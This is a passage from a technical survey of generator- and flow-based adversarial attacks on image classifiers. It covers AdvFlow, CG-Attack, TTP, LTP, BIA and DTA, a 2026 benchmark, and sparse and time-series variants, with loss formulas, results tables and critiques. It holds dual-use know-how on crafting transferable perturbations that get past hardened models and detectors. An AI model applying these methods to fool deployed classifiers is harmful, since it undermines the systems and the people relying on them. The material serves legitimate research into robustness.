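TREMBA's decoder has to learn from surrogates. *AdvFlow* needs none, because it trains a normalizing flow F on clean pictures alone. Because a flow is invertible, every picture x has a hidden code F⁻¹(x). To attack x, AdvFlow searches for a small shift μ of this code:

x′ = clip(F(F⁻¹(x) + μ + σu))

The search is the same as NAttack's, except that the flow replaces NAttack's simple conversion from random numbers to pixels. The search needs the target classifier's scores. The flow was not trained on adversarial examples, so the same flow can be used against any classifier of similar pictures.

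A small random change to the code alters many pixels together, in a way that follows the picture's structure, whereas NAttack's random noise alters each pixel independently. In principle, either method can reach any picture within the budget, because NAttack's mean μ can take any pattern and the flow is invertible. The paper's conclusion that NAttack cannot produce the perturbations that AdvFlow does is therefore too strong. The methods differ in which changes they are likely to try first.

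The flow made the attack worse on ordinary networks. With a budget of 8 and at most 10,000 queries, AdvFlow fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.4% of pictures and NAttack on 100%. On pictures where every tested attack succeeded, AdvFlow needed 949 queries on average and NAttack 238. On photographs of house numbers, AdvFlow succeeded 90.3% of the time and NAttack 98.8%. AdvFlow did better against three CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples. It succeeded on 40.2% to 41.2% of pictures, compared with 36.9% to 39.0% for NAttack, and needed about half as many queries.

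In the table above, AutoZOOM is likewise far worse than NES on VGG-19 but better on the hardened network. Huang and Zhang suspect that the smooth changes produced by a decoder like AutoZOOM's suit hardened networks better than ordinary ones. Learning what images look like thus seems to help only against some targets, and even against those, learning what fools a surrogate, as TREMBA does, helped more.

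The clearest benefit of AdvFlow's training is that its adversarial examples are harder to detect. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored 98.0% on NAttack's pictures and 66.9% on AdvFlow's. When the researchers gave the flow random weights instead of trained ones, the detector scored 99.5%, so the improvement came from training. The effect was smaller on pictures of house numbers, where one of three detectors was slightly better at detecting AdvFlow's pictures than NAttack's.

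### CG-Attack: adapting a flow to the target

*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CG-Attack, which combines knowledge from surrogate models with a conditional normalizing flow trained to produce perturbations δ for a clean image x.

The obvious way to train such a flow is to collect many adversarial examples and maximise their likelihood, but making them takes a long time. Feng and colleagues instead define the distribution they want directly from the surrogate's margin m:

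p(δ | x) ∝ exp(−λ · m(x + δ)) for every δ within the budget.

Perturbations that bring the surrogate closer to a mistake get a higher probability, and the constant λ controls how much higher. Training the flow involves drawing random perturbations, measuring the surrogate's margin for each, and minimising the KL divergence from this target distribution to the flow's. Random perturbations rarely fool a network, so the flow must learn mainly from small differences between margins.

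During the attack, CG-Attack keeps the flow's layers fixed and adjusts only the mean and spread of the noise fed into them, using the target's scores on the image under attack. The fixed layers are meant to carry over what the surrogate and target have in common, while the query-based adjustments correct for differences, such as in architecture or training data. Because the flow depends on the image but not on class labels, the two models don't need the same list of classes.

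Because the flow is invertible, every perturbation has a code, so a poorly chosen surrogate can slow the search but does not put any perturbation out of reach. TREMBA's decoder, by contrast, has only 1,568 inputs and can produce only a small part of the possible perturbations. Feng and colleagues report higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks, both on standard datasets and against a commercial service. DTA, a later attack, also uses a conditional flow but no search.

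### Examples without a clean input

An attacker who doesn't have to alter a particular picture can generate one from scratch. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) trains a GAN to generate pictures of any requested class, then searches the GAN's latent codes for one that produces a picture that should belong to that class but that the classifier mislabels. *AT-GAN* (2019) replaces this search with further training, after which the generator turns random noise directly into such pictures.

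Without a clean input, there is no perturbation to limit. Some defences guarantee correct answers only within a distance ε of a clean picture, so these examples can get past them. There is also no small change that can be assumed to preserve the true class. A picture classified as a 7 may be an adversarial 1 or just a badly drawn 1, so Song and colleagues had to ask people what the pictures showed.

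### Searching a pretrained image model

By 2026, attackers could use large image generators that others had already trained. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use the variational autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator. They encode a clean picture and change its code over 150 gradient steps to raise the loss of a surrogate classifier, without querying the target. At each step they average the loss over four random resizings and crops, so that the adversarial picture still works after the processing that other models apply.

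With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled nine classifiers in 89.9% of cases on average. This average includes ResNet-50 itself, which the attack always fooled. On the other eight, it averaged 88.7%, compared with 82.2% for the best competing attack. The whole advantage came from vision transformers, where the averages were 86.5% and 72.8% respectively. On the other convolutional networks, a competing attack that works on pixels did better.

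The attacks did not have equal budgets, however. Shaar and colleagues set a budget of 16 out of 255 but only penalised changes that exceeded it. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close two pictures are, and a higher value means a smaller difference. If no pixel changes by more than 16, the PSNR must be at least

20 · log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.05 decibels.

The attack's pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.3 decibels with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 18.8 with VGG-16, so many of them must have exceeded the budget. The competing pixel attacks averaged between 24.9 and 27.8. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the nominal budget rose from 4 to 32, which suggests that the penalty has little effect. Some of the distortion comes from the encoder and decoder, since encoding and decoding a clean picture gives a PSNR of 26.0.

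Shaar and colleagues' ablations also suggest that success depends on the size of the change. A plain search over codes succeeded in 96.8% of cases at 19.9 decibels. Regularly smoothing the change to the code reduced the success rate to 82.0% at 23.0 decibels. They did not run the same search on pixels with the same random resizings and distortion, so the pretrained model's contribution remains unclear. People also noticed the changes. Eight participants judged only 19.0% of the attack's pictures to be originals, compared with 91.5% of clean ones.

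Using a pretrained generative model in this way doesn't save time. Shaar and colleagues measured 38 seconds per picture, compared with 0.5 to 23 seconds for the pixel attacks. The decoder is already trained, but each of the 150 steps has to run through it.

### Optimising the starting perturbation

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, return to the idea of giving an ordinary attack a better starting perturbation. Their method, BMAT, chooses that perturbation through bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem is to attack a surrogate model from the starting perturbation. The outer problem is to choose the starting perturbation so that the result of the inner attack also fools a second model.

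BMAT solves this approximately in rounds:

1. Starting from the current perturbation, take several steps that raise the surrogate's loss. At each step, also adjust a temporary copy of the surrogate's weights to lower the loss, so that the attack doesn't rely on weaknesses that disappear easily.
2. Test the result on the second model, which can be another network or a randomised version of the surrogate.
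3. Estimate how the starting perturbation should change to raise the second model's loss, and update it.

After a few rounds, BMAT runs a standard attack of about ten steps from the final starting point. It optimises the starting point anew during each attack, so what it learns doesn't carry over to the next batch of pictures. NAttack's regression network, by contrast, learns from many pictures and then predicts a starting point in one pass.

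BMAT still outperforms PGD when both use 40 steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD's average success rate on ten target models was 13.4% with 10 steps and 13.7% with 40, while BMAT's was 18.6% with 40 steps in total. BMAT also used a second model, Inception v3, which gave it information that PGD lacked. When Liu and colleagues replaced Inception v3 with a randomised version of ResNet-50, the average was 18.9%, so BMAT doesn't depend on a second architecture. Nearly half of that improvement came from one target, MobileNet, where success rose from 36.6% to 63.2%. Success against a standard vision transformer stayed at about 4%.

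The underlying attack mattered more than the starting point. Without BMAT, an existing attack that combines momentum with random resizing averaged 39.5% on the same ten models. Adding the fast version of BMAT, again with only ResNet-50, raised this to 46.5% and increased the time per picture from 0.35 to 1.49 seconds.

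## 2019 to 2026: maps that work on unseen models and unseen data

TREMBA and BMAT adjust to each picture during the attack. A generator used on its own cannot, so its weights must already contain whatever it needs to fool an unfamiliar model. The first generators were poor at this. Baluja and Fischer's, for instance, seldom fooled a digit classifier that differed from the one used in training only in its random starting weights. Training a new generator for every target also uses up much of the computation that a learned map is supposed to save. From 2019 on, much of the research on learned maps therefore tried to make one generator work in many situations.

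*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) distinguishes three things that can change between training and attack: the target's architecture, its data and its task. Success under one change is weak evidence of success under the others, and "cross-domain" doesn't refer to the same change in every paper.

### Training on paintings

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings or 50,000 pages of comics, then used them to attack ImageNet photographs. The generator redraws the whole picture, and a clipping step brings every pixel back within the perturbation budget. A frozen classifier then processes both the clean and the altered picture. Its prediction for the clean picture serves as the label, so the training pictures don't need to be labelled.

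The main novelty is the loss. Let a be the logits for the clean picture and a′ the logits for the altered one. Ordinary cross-entropy depends on a′ alone. The relativistic loss, which the generator learns to raise, depends on how far each logit has moved:

L = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture the logits (5, 1, 0), and the generator has changed them to (3, 2, 0). The classifier still gives the first class, which is correct, a probability of 0.71. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the first logit is 0.71 − 1 = −0.29. The relativistic loss instead applies softmax to the changed logits minus the clean ones, (−2, 1, 0), which gives the first class 0.04 and a gradient of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. The gradient for lowering that logit further is therefore over three times as large.

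The gradients of ordinary cross-entropy and the relativistic loss differ most on images where the generator hasn't moved the classifier's logits. If the classifier assigns 99.9% probability to the correct class, cross-entropy gives a gradient of only −0.001. With 1,000 classes, the relativistic loss gives −0.999 whatever that probability is. Carlini and Wagner had chosen a margin between logits partly because cross-entropy has this weakness.

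In Naseer and colleagues' own comparison, most of the generator's ability to work across domains was there without the relativistic loss, although they credit the loss with that ability. They trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152 and tested them on four other ImageNet classifiers. The fooling rates were between 66.5% and 79.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and between 75.2% and 87.0% with the relativistic loss, a useful gain of seven to nine percentage points.

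The surrogate matters more than the training pictures. In most of the experiments, the generator trains on paintings or comics, but the surrogate classifier was trained on ImageNet, so the attacker still has indirect information about ImageNet's pictures. In a harder test, the surrogate was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, so neither the pictures nor the surrogate came from ImageNet. The table gives the fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255.

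| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on paintings against ChexNet | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics against ChexNet | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

When the training images were also X-rays, the generator beat random noise by only about four percentage points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% and 72% without knowledge of the target's data, but those are for a perturbation budget of 32, at which random noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61.1% of photographs.

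The abstract's figure of roughly 99% at a budget of 10 comes from the easier setting. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the same network, on 99.0% of photographs, but it fooled ResNet-152 on only 47.9%. Training on ImageNet raised the ResNet-152 rate to 52.6%, and training on comics raised it to 58.2%. The single universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did better than all three generators, at 63.4%. When ResNet-152 was the surrogate and VGG-16 the target, the painting generator reached 87.0% and the universal perturbation 47.0%. A generator that adapts to each picture therefore does not always transfer better than one fixed pattern, and the results depend heavily on the surrogate.

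The generator trained on paintings fooled other networks more often than TI-DIM, a per-example attack that combines momentum with random resizing and a smoothed gradient. The tests used Inception v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and 1,000 photographs. On three ordinary networks, the generator's average fooling rate was 99.5%, compared with 67.9% for TI-DIM. On three networks hardened with adversarial examples made for other models, the averages were 81.7% for the generator with smoothed outputs and 43.8% for TI-DIM. Naseer and colleagues call these absolute gains of 46.6% and 86.5%, but those figures are relative. The absolute gains are 32 and 38 percentage points.

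As training went on, the generator became better at fooling ordinary networks and worse at fooling hardened ones. The researchers therefore got their result on hardened networks by stopping training early, when the generator did best on such models. An attacker who can't test on the target would have to guess when to stop, or use a hardened model of their own to decide.

### Disrupting features instead of answers

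Cross-entropy, relativistic or not, is computed from the surrogate's final class scores. Those depend on the surrogate's own list of classes and on where it happens to draw the boundaries between them. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* proposes attacking the middle of the network instead. If f_l(x) is the array of numbers that layer l computes from picture x, the generator learns to maximise

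‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖₂²

where x′ is the altered picture. No label or class appears in this loss. The method is usually called LTP, after the title of the paper.

A change that scrambles the surrogate's middle layers has a good chance of scrambling another network's too, because networks with different architectures compute similar things halfway through. Nakka and Salzmann measured this similarity with centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two networks represent a set of pictures in the same way up to rotation and scaling. For the layers they attacked, the score between networks was typically above 0.75. However, high similarity on clean pictures doesn't guarantee similar reactions to altered ones.

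*NAT* finds that training with this loss leads LTP's generator to strongly disrupt only a few neurons, which respond to closely related concepts, and leave most of the others nearly unchanged. The squared distance encourages this. Suppose a perturbation can shift four neurons by a total of 4 units. Shifting each by 1 gives a loss of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while shifting a single neuron by 4 gives 4² = 16. The attack may then fail on another network that doesn't rely on the same concept. *NAT* therefore trains generators to disrupt individual neurons selected from the layer.

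*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a feature loss to attack targets that differ from the attacker's classifiers in training data and task as well as architecture. The attacker has ImageNet and classifiers trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's training data or classes and cannot query the target. This reverses the 2019 setting, in which the target was trained on ImageNet and the attacker lacked it. The newer setting is more realistic, because anyone can download ImageNet but few outsiders know what data a company's classifier was trained on.

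Their attack, BIA, trains the generator to minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and altered pictures' features at one middle layer. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so the generator gains nothing by simply making all the features larger. Training takes one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. Zhang and colleagues also propose two additions:

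- Random normalisation shifts and rescales the brightness and contrast of each training picture by random amounts before the surrogate sees it, to imitate datasets with different statistics. The contrast of ImageNet pictures, for example, is about twice that of photographs of house numbers.
- Domain-agnostic attention averages the layer's channels into one map, which tends to highlight the object even if the surrogate has never seen that kind of object. The loss then gives more weight to features in the highlighted places.

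The next table gives classifiers' accuracy under attacks that used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. The last row averages nine classifiers, three each for bird species, car models and aircraft types. The cross-domain generator is the relativistic one, here trained on ImageNet.

| Target's data | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Cross-domain generator | BIA | BIA with random normalisation |
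|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 79.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 74.3% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | 90.9% | 84.3% | 69.9% | 51.1% | 43.2% |

These effects are large for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, at least on some datasets. The attention map helped most on the bird, car and aircraft datasets, where it lowered average accuracy to 40.7%. It made hardly any difference on the other four.

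Resemblance to ImageNet can't fully explain how much the attack affected each classifier. The attack had almost no effect on the house-number classifier, perhaps because digits have little in common with ImageNet's animals and objects. But the STL-10 classifier lost only ten points, even though STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet itself.

The advantage of the feature loss also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-19, the average accuracy over the first four datasets was 59.9% under plain BIA and 74.3% under the cross-domain generator. With ResNet-152 the difference was only about one percentage point, and with DenseNet-169 the cross-domain generator was slightly better. BIA outperformed the cross-domain generator for all four surrogates only with random normalisation.

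### Steering pictures towards a chosen class

Disrupting a network's features is enough to cause a wrong prediction, but to make an unknown model predict a particular class, the generator has to add a perturbation that other networks also classify as that class.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, do this by making altered pictures resemble real pictures of the target class inside a frozen network. Their method, TTP, takes a batch of source pictures and a batch of, say, fire trucks. It passes the altered source pictures and the unaltered fire trucks through the network and converts each output into probabilities. If P′ stands for the outputs on altered pictures and Q for those on fire trucks, the first part of the loss is

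KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′).

The sum of the two divergences is symmetric. The second part of the loss repeats the calculation for randomly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the source pictures, which the generator alters separately. Within each batch, the third part measures how similar the altered pictures are to the altered copies and how similar the fire trucks are to each other, and penalises differences between these two patterns of similarity.

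The name "distribution matching" overstates what the first part does. The formula pairs each altered picture with a randomly chosen picture of a fire truck and compares their two outputs, so it never estimates either distribution as a whole. Its goal is still more realistic than that of ordinary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is lowest when "fire truck" gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets 0, while a real photograph of a fire truck also gets some probability for ambulances and tow trucks. Baluja and Fischer's reranking function had a similar purpose, but it kept the source picture's secondary classes instead of the target's.

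The loss works with any output vector, so the frozen network doesn't need to be a classifier. When Naseer and colleagues used MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, TTP still transferred better than GAP and the cross-domain generator did with a classifier trained on labelled pictures. The attacker still has to collect pictures of the target class, which is a form of labelling.

Each generator trained for 20 epochs on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and 1,300 pictures of its one target class. The table gives average success rates for ten target classes on four networks not used in training, with 49,950 pictures per target and a budget of 16. Po-TRIP was the strongest of the per-example attacks in this comparison.

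| Attack | Surrogate ResNet-50 | Surrogate VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Po-TRIP | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| GAP | 64.2% | 11.4% |
| Cross-domain generator | 69.4% | 11.6% |
| TTP | 79.7% | 37.9% |

All three generators far outperformed the per-example attack. Training on paintings instead of ImageNet lowered TTP's average success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate only slightly, to 77.5%, which agrees with the untargeted results of 2019. Using four ResNets as surrogates instead of one raised success on VGG-19 from 78.2% to 90.4%. In a test of a hundred target classes, TTP's success rate was between 69.6% and 77.5% on four unseen networks, so the ten original targets weren't unusually easy.

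TTP almost always failed against hardened networks at a budget of 16 out of 255. Naseer and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples with a budget of only 1 out of 255, and it succeeded on 0.6% of pictures with one surrogate and 1.2% with four. Doubling TTP's budget to 32 raised these rates to 16.4% and 34.2%, but made the changes clearly visible.

### The 2026 benchmark

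Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of the attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, from February 2026, tests over a hundred attacks under common conditions, with a budget of 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless stated otherwise. The attacks are tested against eight ordinary networks (four convolutional, four vision transformers or close relatives) and five defences. One is a model trained on adversarial examples. Another, randomised smoothing, averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of the image. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation before classification.

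The table compares the two leading generators with six per-example attacks. GRA averages gradients at several points near the current picture. DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures more closely, then runs a search on the retrained surrogate. OPS averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the picture. The last column leaves out ResNet-50, because the published average includes it.

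| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Model trained on adversarial examples | Average, all 13 | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| Cross-domain generator | 99.2% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
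| LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

LTP's average is roughly twice that of MI-FGSM, the baseline in many papers on generators, and it needs only one network pass per image. FGSM is the only search in the table that needs a comparable amount of computation, and LTP's average is 45 points higher. This is probably the strongest evidence that learned maps offer more than convenience. It doesn't show that they transfer better than per-example optimisation in general, since DRA and OPS both score well above LTP. MEF, the best of the attacks that only change how the gradient is calculated, scores slightly above it, at 77.5%.

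Many of the stronger recent searches compute gradients for a large number of copies of the picture at every step, and Wang and colleagues criticise papers for not reporting how much computation this takes. They also warn against comparing attacks from different categories, partly because attackers can combine them. DRA, for example, combines a search with a surrogate that is retrained only once, much as a generator is trained only once. Its lead suggests that an attacker may do better to retrain the surrogate and still search for each input than to train a generator.

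Wang and colleagues describe each method in this benchmark but don't list the training pictures, the number of epochs or the surrogate for each generator. The general rule would make ResNet-50 the surrogate, yet LTP and the cross-domain generator both did slightly better against VGG-16 than against ResNet-50. Three of the other five generators did better against VGG-16 by 18 to 22 points, so some generators may have trained against a different network. If VGG-16 was the surrogate for the two leaders, leaving it out instead of ResNet-50 gives averages of 73.0% for LTP and 67.2% for the cross-domain generator, and the ranking doesn't change.

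LTP's results differ widely between targets. It fooled the three convolutional networks other than ResNet-50 at least 98.4% of the time. The rates were also high for Visformer, which mixes convolutions with a transformer (98.4%), and for Swin, a transformer that works on local windows (94.1%). The rate was 69.7% on PiT and 53.5% on the standard ViT. DSVA, which trains on features from two self-supervised transformers, was the best generator against ViT at 56.3%, but its overall average was only 58.5%.

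The result on the model trained on adversarial examples is worse than it looks. At 41.1%, LTP is barely above I-FGSM's 39.7%, and both figures include mistakes that have nothing to do with an attack. The benchmark's formula counts every wrong answer on an altered picture as a success, even if the model also gets the clean picture wrong. Wang and colleagues don't give this model's clean error, but the weakest untargeted attack in the benchmark scores 38.4% against it. If the clean error is about 38%, the model classifies 62% of clean pictures correctly, and LTP makes it err on only about

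(41.1 − 38) / 62 = 5%

of those. The same estimate gives 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. It assumes that an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it is rough, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

The same pattern holds for randomised smoothing, against which I-FGSM succeeds 26.2% of the time, LTP 29.4% and DRA 85.7%. LTP succeeds 97.3% of the time against HGD and about a quarter of the time against DiffPure, so how well an attack transfers to defended models can depend heavily on the defence.

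Errors on clean pictures barely affect targeted success rates, because a model that misclassifies a clean picture will rarely choose the attacker's class by accident. Against the model trained on adversarial examples, TTP succeeded on 0.2% of pictures, as did M3D, a later generator that trains against two classifiers and learns to reduce their disagreement. Nearly all per-example attacks did as badly, but OPS succeeded on 45.2%.

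Across 13 models, the generators TTP and M3D averaged 29.9% and 46.8%. L2T, a per-example attack that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, reached 56.6% in 300 steps. Generators had scored several times higher than per-example attacks in the 2021 comparison, but L2T's result shows that most of that lead was due to weak per-example attacks.

In this benchmark, "DTA" stands for Direction Tuning Attack, a per-example method with an average of 41.2%. It is unrelated to the distribution transform attack of 2023, which the benchmark doesn't include.

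### Fewer pixels

Generators have also spread to attacks with a different kind of budget. A sparse attack changes only a small share of the pixels, called the density. A sparse generator produces two things for each picture, a mask that selects pixels and the values to add there. Its loss is

L_adv + λ · L_spa,

where the first term rewards mistakes by the surrogate and the second penalises large masks. The attacker sets λ before training but finds out only afterwards what density it leads to.

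Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, adjust λ after every epoch. If ρₜ is the measured average density and ρ* the desired one, the update is

eₜ = (ρₜ − ρ*) / ρ*

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − c) · vₜ + κ · eₜ

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + vₜ₊₁)

Suppose λ is 0.003, κ is 0.001, c is 0.5 and the desired density is 10%. A measured density of 30% gives an error of 2, and λ rises to 0.005. If the density then falls to 8%, the error is −0.2, but half of the previous adjustment carries over, so λ still rises slightly, to 0.0058. If the density stays low, λ then falls. Existing methods keep λ fixed within each stage of training, so they push the generator to drop pixels just as strongly after it has reached the target.

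Song and Jung trained generators against ResNet-50 with a desired density of 10% and a per-pixel limit of 10 out of 255. They counted only pictures that the target model classifies correctly before alteration, which avoids the weakness in Wang and colleagues' measure. The table shows average success rates on five convolutional networks and five transformers. GPG and TSAA are earlier sparse generators, and sPGD is the best of the per-example attacks tested.

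| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| TSAA | 75.4% | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| TSAA with feedback | 84.6% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| GPG | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| GPG with feedback | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% |

The generators do worse than the search on the surrogate but better on everything else. Feedback improved the averages but not every result. GPG's success rose from 35.8% to 62.9% on DenseNet-161 but fell from 18.4% to 13.5% on Inception v3. A third generator, EGS-TSSA, which can change only regions important to the surrogate, barely improved with feedback.

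The older generators' lead also depended on a lenient budget, since they kept to 10% only on average and could exceed it on difficult pictures. When Song and Jung required every picture to stay within 10%, over 60% of the perturbations from GPG and TSAA were too large and counted as failures. The success rate over all ten targets fell to 8.0% for GPG and 6.4% for TSAA, while sPGD reached 13.6%. With feedback, both generators moved back ahead of the searches, partly because more of their perturbations fitted the budget and partly because they fooled the model on more of the same pictures. A search can enforce a limit on each input by construction, but a map that has learned to respect the limit only on average may exceed it on most inputs.

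### Time series

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, apply the same approach to time series, such as a household's electricity use over a day. The classifier f decides between two classes. The generator G learns to minimise the classification loss for the wrong one:

L(f(x + ε · tanh(G(x))), ¬y)

Here ¬y is the opposite of the true label. As in TREMBA, tanh keeps every change within the budget and lets gradients through during training. For the attack, GENADA replaces tanh with the sign function, so every value in the series moves by exactly ε, the whole budget. The generator was not trained with the sign function, however, and on a classifier whose loss is far from linear, the extra movement could overshoot.

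An iterative version applies the generator T times, with a budget of ε/T at each step. Training through all the steps would take a lot of memory, so gradients flow through only the last few steps at first, and through more in later epochs. This is slower than a single pass, but the map can adjust to its own earlier changes.

A third version runs I-FGSM on the training series, saves the perturbations, and trains the generator to reproduce them without further access to the classifier's gradients. GENADA's description of its setting as black-box is only partly justified. The trained generator needs no gradients to attack, but every version needs them beforehand, either during training or to create the stored examples.

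Baronov and colleagues tested recurrent, convolutional and transformer-based classifiers on three public datasets, PowerCons, GunPoint and Strawberry. They report attacks that are about as strong as FGSM and I-FGSM and take less time per series than the strong baselines. These time series are a favourable case because each has fewer than 250 values, a size at which Amos expects learned maps to work well.

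GENADA shows that the training procedure also works for time series, but the attacker still has to train a new generator on them. For images, a single trained generator transfers to other ordinary architectures, more reliably to convolutional networks than to transformers, and to some collections of photographs it was not trained on. It transfers much less well when its surrogate model was trained only on X-rays, and the best generators in the 2026 benchmark have hardly any effect on a model trained on adversarial examples.

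## 2023: translating the clean distribution into the adversarial one

The distribution transform attack (DTA) learns from existing adversarial examples, whereas most of the generators described so far learn from a classifier's response to their outputs. Liu and colleagues run an ordinary gradient attack on tens of thousands of pictures, then train a conditional normalizing flow to produce similar adversarial pictures. Given a new clean picture, the flow can produce any number of candidates, which the attacker sends to the target model one at a time until the model's prediction changes.

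Strictly speaking, the flow learns P(x′ | x), the distribution of adversarial versions of a given picture x. This gives the transformation from P(x) to P(x′) that Liu and colleagues describe, because drawing x from P(x) and then x′ from P(x′ | x) produces a sample from P(x′).

### Shared training data, shared weaknesses

Liu and colleagues assume that classifiers trained on the same data make similar mistakes. They reason that such classifiers all approximate the same distribution of pictures, so the inputs outside it are also much the same for all of them. Adversarial examples are mostly inputs of this kind. Those found by attacking one classifier would then be samples from a distribution that other classifiers share, and a generator that learns this distribution should fool classifiers that were not used to train it.

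This claim is too strong as stated. As Goodfellow pointed out, each attack procedure defines its own adversarial distribution, so PGD examples for one network and MI-FGSM examples for three networks come from different distributions. Networks trained on the same data don't necessarily share weaknesses either. Baluja and Fischer's altered digits seldom fooled a classifier that differed from the original only in its random starting weights.

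DTA can work under a weaker assumption, that examples which fool several surrogates share features a network can learn. In an experiment that supports this, Liu and colleagues made training examples with one to five ImageNet classifiers and tested the resulting flows on five other classifiers. Attacks succeeded more often on all five as the number of surrogates grew. If one distribution covered every classifier, a single surrogate should have been nearly enough. Four of the five test classifiers were also closely related to a surrogate, as VGG-16 is to VGG-19, which makes transfer easier.

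### The method step by step

DTA has five steps:

1. Attack one or more surrogates with a white-box method, and store each clean picture x with its adversarial version x′.
2. Pass each clean picture through a fixed VGG-19 classifier and keep the features c(x) from its last convolutional layers.
3. Train a flow f, which turns random noise z and the features c(x) into a picture, so that the stored x′ becomes likely.
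4. Run the trained flow backwards on all the stored adversarial examples, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting codes.
5. To attack a new picture, draw z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, compute f(z; c(x)), clip the result to the perturbation budget, and query the target. If its answer is still right, draw a new z.

For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues collected the adversarial examples by running PGD on a ResNet-50. For house numbers and ImageNet, they ran MI-FGSM on three networks at once. They made the ImageNet examples from about 30,000 validation images and took the 1,000 test images from the rest of the validation set. If MI-FGSM takes its usual ten steps, collecting the ImageNet examples requires about 900,000 forward and backward passes for each perturbation budget before training begins.

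The last step uses the target's answer only to decide when to stop. Hard-label queries are therefore enough, but a failed attempt doesn't improve the next one. Clipping then works as follows:

x′ = clip(x + clip(f(z; c(x)) − x, −ε, ε), 0, 1)

The inner clip limits the change to each pixel, and the outer one keeps the pixel in the valid range. If a clean pixel has the value 100 out of 255 and the budget is 8, an output of 130 is clipped to 108. A flow that reproduces the image poorly can therefore still produce a candidate within the budget, but many of the candidate's pixels will differ from the clean image by exactly ε, in the direction of the flow's error.

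### Why the flow needs the clean picture

Without the clean picture as a condition, the flow would generate an adversarial picture, but not an altered version of the attacker's chosen picture. Liu and colleagues also give a statistical reason for the conditioning. An adversarial perturbation is tiny compared with the edges and textures of a photograph, so a model that has to learn the whole picture from scratch will barely capture it. With conditioning, the clean picture should account for most of the content and the noise for the perturbation.

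DTA achieves this only in part, because the flow receives features instead of pixels. Liu and colleagues chose high-level features because the raw picture gives the flow's internal networks too little useful information. But in a standard VGG-19, the last convolutional layer describes a 224-by-224 picture on a 14-by-14 grid, with one cell for every 16 by 16 pixels. Such features show roughly what is where, but they record exact pixel values poorly. The flow must therefore generate the fine detail as well as the perturbation, so much of its training probably goes into making a plausible picture. CG-Attack avoids this problem because its conditional flow generates only the perturbation.

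### Inside the flow

DTA builds on Glow, a normalizing flow for images. Each flow step has three layers, all of them easy to invert:

- Actnorm multiplies each channel by a number and adds another number.
- A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position with an invertible matrix.
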